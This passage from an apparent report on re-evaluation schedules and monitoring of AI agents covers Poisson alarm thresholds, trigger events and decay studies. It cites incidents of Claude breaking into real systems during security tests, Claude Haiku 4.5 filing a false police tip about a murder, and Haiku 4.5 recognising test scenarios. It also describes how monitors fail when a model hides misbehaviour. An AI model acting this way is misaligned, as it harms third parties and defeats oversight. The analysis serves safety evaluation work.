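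*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a miss of this sort. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The scan found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Repeating the scan on the same 141,000 transcripts would not have found it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe.

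### Monitoring real use

A developer can also count misbehaviour in real conversations and retest when the count is too high. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 turns, and an automated grader checks 100,000 turns at the end of each week. If cases are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an alarm at 16 or more, the chance of a false alarm in any week is

1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ 10ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to 15,

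which is about 5%. If the true rate doubles to 20, the same sum with 20 in place of 10 gives an 84% chance of an alarm. By the formula for imperfect tests, the average delay before the alarm is about five days, compared with a month for a perfect test every two months.

A 5% chance of a false alarm each week, though, adds up to a 93% chance of at least one over a year. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way would get about one false alarm a week. Larger samples mostly solve this. With a million turns and a forecast of 100 cases, an alarm set at 132 goes off falsely about once in 800 weeks and almost always catches a doubling of the rate.

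An alarm may also go off only because the forecast was wrong from the start. OpenAI's simulated forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 15 from the day of release, the alarm goes off in 43% of weeks even though nothing has changed. A developer can avoid this by replacing the forecast with the rate measured in the first few weeks, once it has decided that this rate is acceptable.

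Clustered cases also cause false alarms. If each affected user tends to provoke four bad replies in a row, the ten expected cases come from 2.5 users on average, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 24%. It is safer to count affected users than turns.

None of this works for rare behaviour, for the same reason that simulations miss it. If a failure occurs once in 10 million turns, the developer would have to check 100 million turns to catch a doubling as reliably as before. At the doubled rate, about 20 failures would have happened by then, which is too many if even one could give someone instructions for making a weapon.

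Monitoring can also fail when a model gets better at hiding what it does. Suppose the true rate doubles from 12.5 to 25 per 100,000 while the share the grader recognises falls from 80% to 40%. The measured rate is 10 per 100,000 both times. User complaints provide a check, but only on problems that users notice. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, consistent with the improvement reviewers saw. They caution that the number of complaints also depends on how willing users are to complain.

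### A false police tip

An incident that Anthropic reported in October 2026 shows how long a single bad action can go unnoticed. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, falsely writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

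One tip would not have triggered an alarm based on counts. Complaints wouldn't have revealed it either, because the tip had gone to spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. A review of all such transcripts every two months would have reached it by mid-September at the latest, but the reviewers would also have had to recognise it as a problem. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

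The tip caused little harm, and finding it sooner would hardly have reduced that harm. The delay mattered because the same set-up could have produced more tips in the meantime. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. L in the inspection formula should therefore include all the harm the behaviour might cause before someone finds it, not just the harm from the first case.

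### Events that should trigger a new evaluation

A developer that knows it has changed something needn't wait for the next scheduled test. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Event | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| The longest permitted run doubles | Success and conduct at the new length, especially late in the run |
| The agent gets a tool that can send, delete or pay | Tasks that use the tool, including some where the agent should stop |
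| The developer adds saved memory, or the notes grow tenfold | The same tasks without notes and with notes from real use |
| A risky use doubles its share, or the product launches in a new language | The overall failure rate, recalculated from the old results, plus new tests for requests they didn't cover |
| The model's weights change | Everything, with the old and new versions run side by side |
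| The instructions or filters change | The behaviour they control, plus a sample of everything else |
| An alarm goes off or an incident occurs | The behaviour involved, plus a search of older logs for similar cases |

Most of these tests can be much smaller than a full evaluation, so they are worth running even when a harmful change is less likely. Suppose a developer adds an email tool one month before its next scheduled test, and waiting until then would cost $1 million if the tool has caused a harmful change. Running a full $200,000 evaluation now is worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is above 20%, while a $20,000 test of email tasks alone is worthwhile at any chance above 2%.

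The developer should measure each change from the last evaluation rather than from the previous update, as under Anthropic's rule for new models, because four successive increases of 20% roughly double the length of a run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate for an AI system list the conditions it depends on and define what counts as a material change. It adds that experts haven't agreed on what should trigger a new certification, and warns auditors not to overreact to every update.

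Customers who rent a model from another company may not know that a trigger has occurred. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether language models favoured some startup founders over others when choosing investments. A year after the first tests, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn another from the service used for the tests. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The notice of changes that providers promised ranged from none to six months.

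The successor models also favoured elite universities, but by different amounts. A customer could therefore learn the direction of the bias from an old audit, but not its size. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a model changes, and wants every response labelled with the model version that produced it.

Triggers won't catch everything, even for developers with good records. The interviewing agent's reliability also changed between logged releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern about rules that require a test only after a jump in capability, because by the time someone notices the jump, it may already be too large for the safeguards. Developers should therefore also test on a schedule, but triggers let them do so less often. If triggers catch 60% of harmful changes immediately, only 0.04 harmful changes a month are left for the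 scheduled tests to catch, and the best interval grows from two months to 3.2.

### A study that would measure the decay

To replace the guesses in these calculations, researchers would need to follow a set of agents for about a year. They would have to keep the model versions fixed, so they would probably need models whose weights they can store. Three of Facchini's four models were no longer available in the original way after a year. Half of the agents could save notes and half could start fresh each time.

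The researchers would test every agent in January and measure its performance on real customers' current tasks that month and again in February, April, July and the following January. Each time, they would use tasks of several lengths, repeat the original test and give the agents a new test made from current tasks. The invented correlations below show how the researchers would use the old and fresh scores to separate the causes of a decline.

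| Score used to predict July performance | If the agents have changed | If the work has changed |
|---|---|---|
| January test, taken in January | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| January test, repeated in July | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| New test made from July's tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The researchers would also have to run part of each test twice on the same day, to separate noise from real change.

Differences between graders are a further source of error. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If the stricter reviewer replaces the other on half of a batch, the average score falls by about 0.4, which would hide most of the 0.53 improvement they found over five months. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because one reviewer scored part of every batch. A study of decay needs the same overlap and a dated log of every change to each agent.

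Measuring a decline in validity would still take many agents. If early and late performance correlate at 0.80, researchers need about 100 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.60 to 0.45. Few groups could find that many distinct agents, since agents built on the same model share most of its faults.

Developers could get a useful estimate of the rate of harmful changes from a much smaller study than they would need to measure validity. Suppose researchers follow five products for a year and find six harmful changes, or 0.1 a month for each product. The 95% interval for the rate is wide, from 0.04 to 0.22. But with the same costs as before, it implies that the best time between tests is probably 1.4 to 3.3 months.

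### Cost, leaked tests and false reassurance

Testing every two months at $200,000 a time costs $1.2 million a year, which a small developer may not be able to afford. If its harmful changes cost only $10,000 a month, the square-root formula gives an interval of 20 months, but that is outside the range where the formula works. The exact equation for average cost has no solution, so no schedule of $200,000 tests would save more than it costs. If the developer instead uses a smaller test that costs $2,000, the best interval is again about two months.

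Staff time is limited as well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that overly frequent checks can cause "assurance fatigue". Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation is worth nothing if the company will make the same repairs whatever the result, so a developer with no engineers free to fix problems should pay for engineers before evaluations.

Repeated tests can also leak into training. A developer can detect this by keeping an old version of the model and giving both the old and new versions a secret set of new questions. Suppose the old version scores 80% on both the familiar and the secret questions, while the new one scores 92% on the familiar questions and 84% on the secret ones. The old version's equal scores show that the two sets are about equally hard, so 8 points of the new version's 12-point gain on the familiar questions come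 from familiarity. The developer has to replace the secret questions once it starts using them to guide training.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. If a test catches half of all harmful changes and is run every 1.2 months, there is still about an 11% chance that a harmful change is present just after a test that found nothing. The chance is higher if the model recognises the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the police tip. In test scenarios about blackmail and murder, it had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations and chose not to publish them in full.

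A developer can at least plant known faults and measure how often its tests miss them. If the test finds 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for p is 27% to 73%, which puts the best re-evaluation interval between 0.8 and 1.5 months. But developers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and those probably would not have included a form submission that nobody had thought to forbid.
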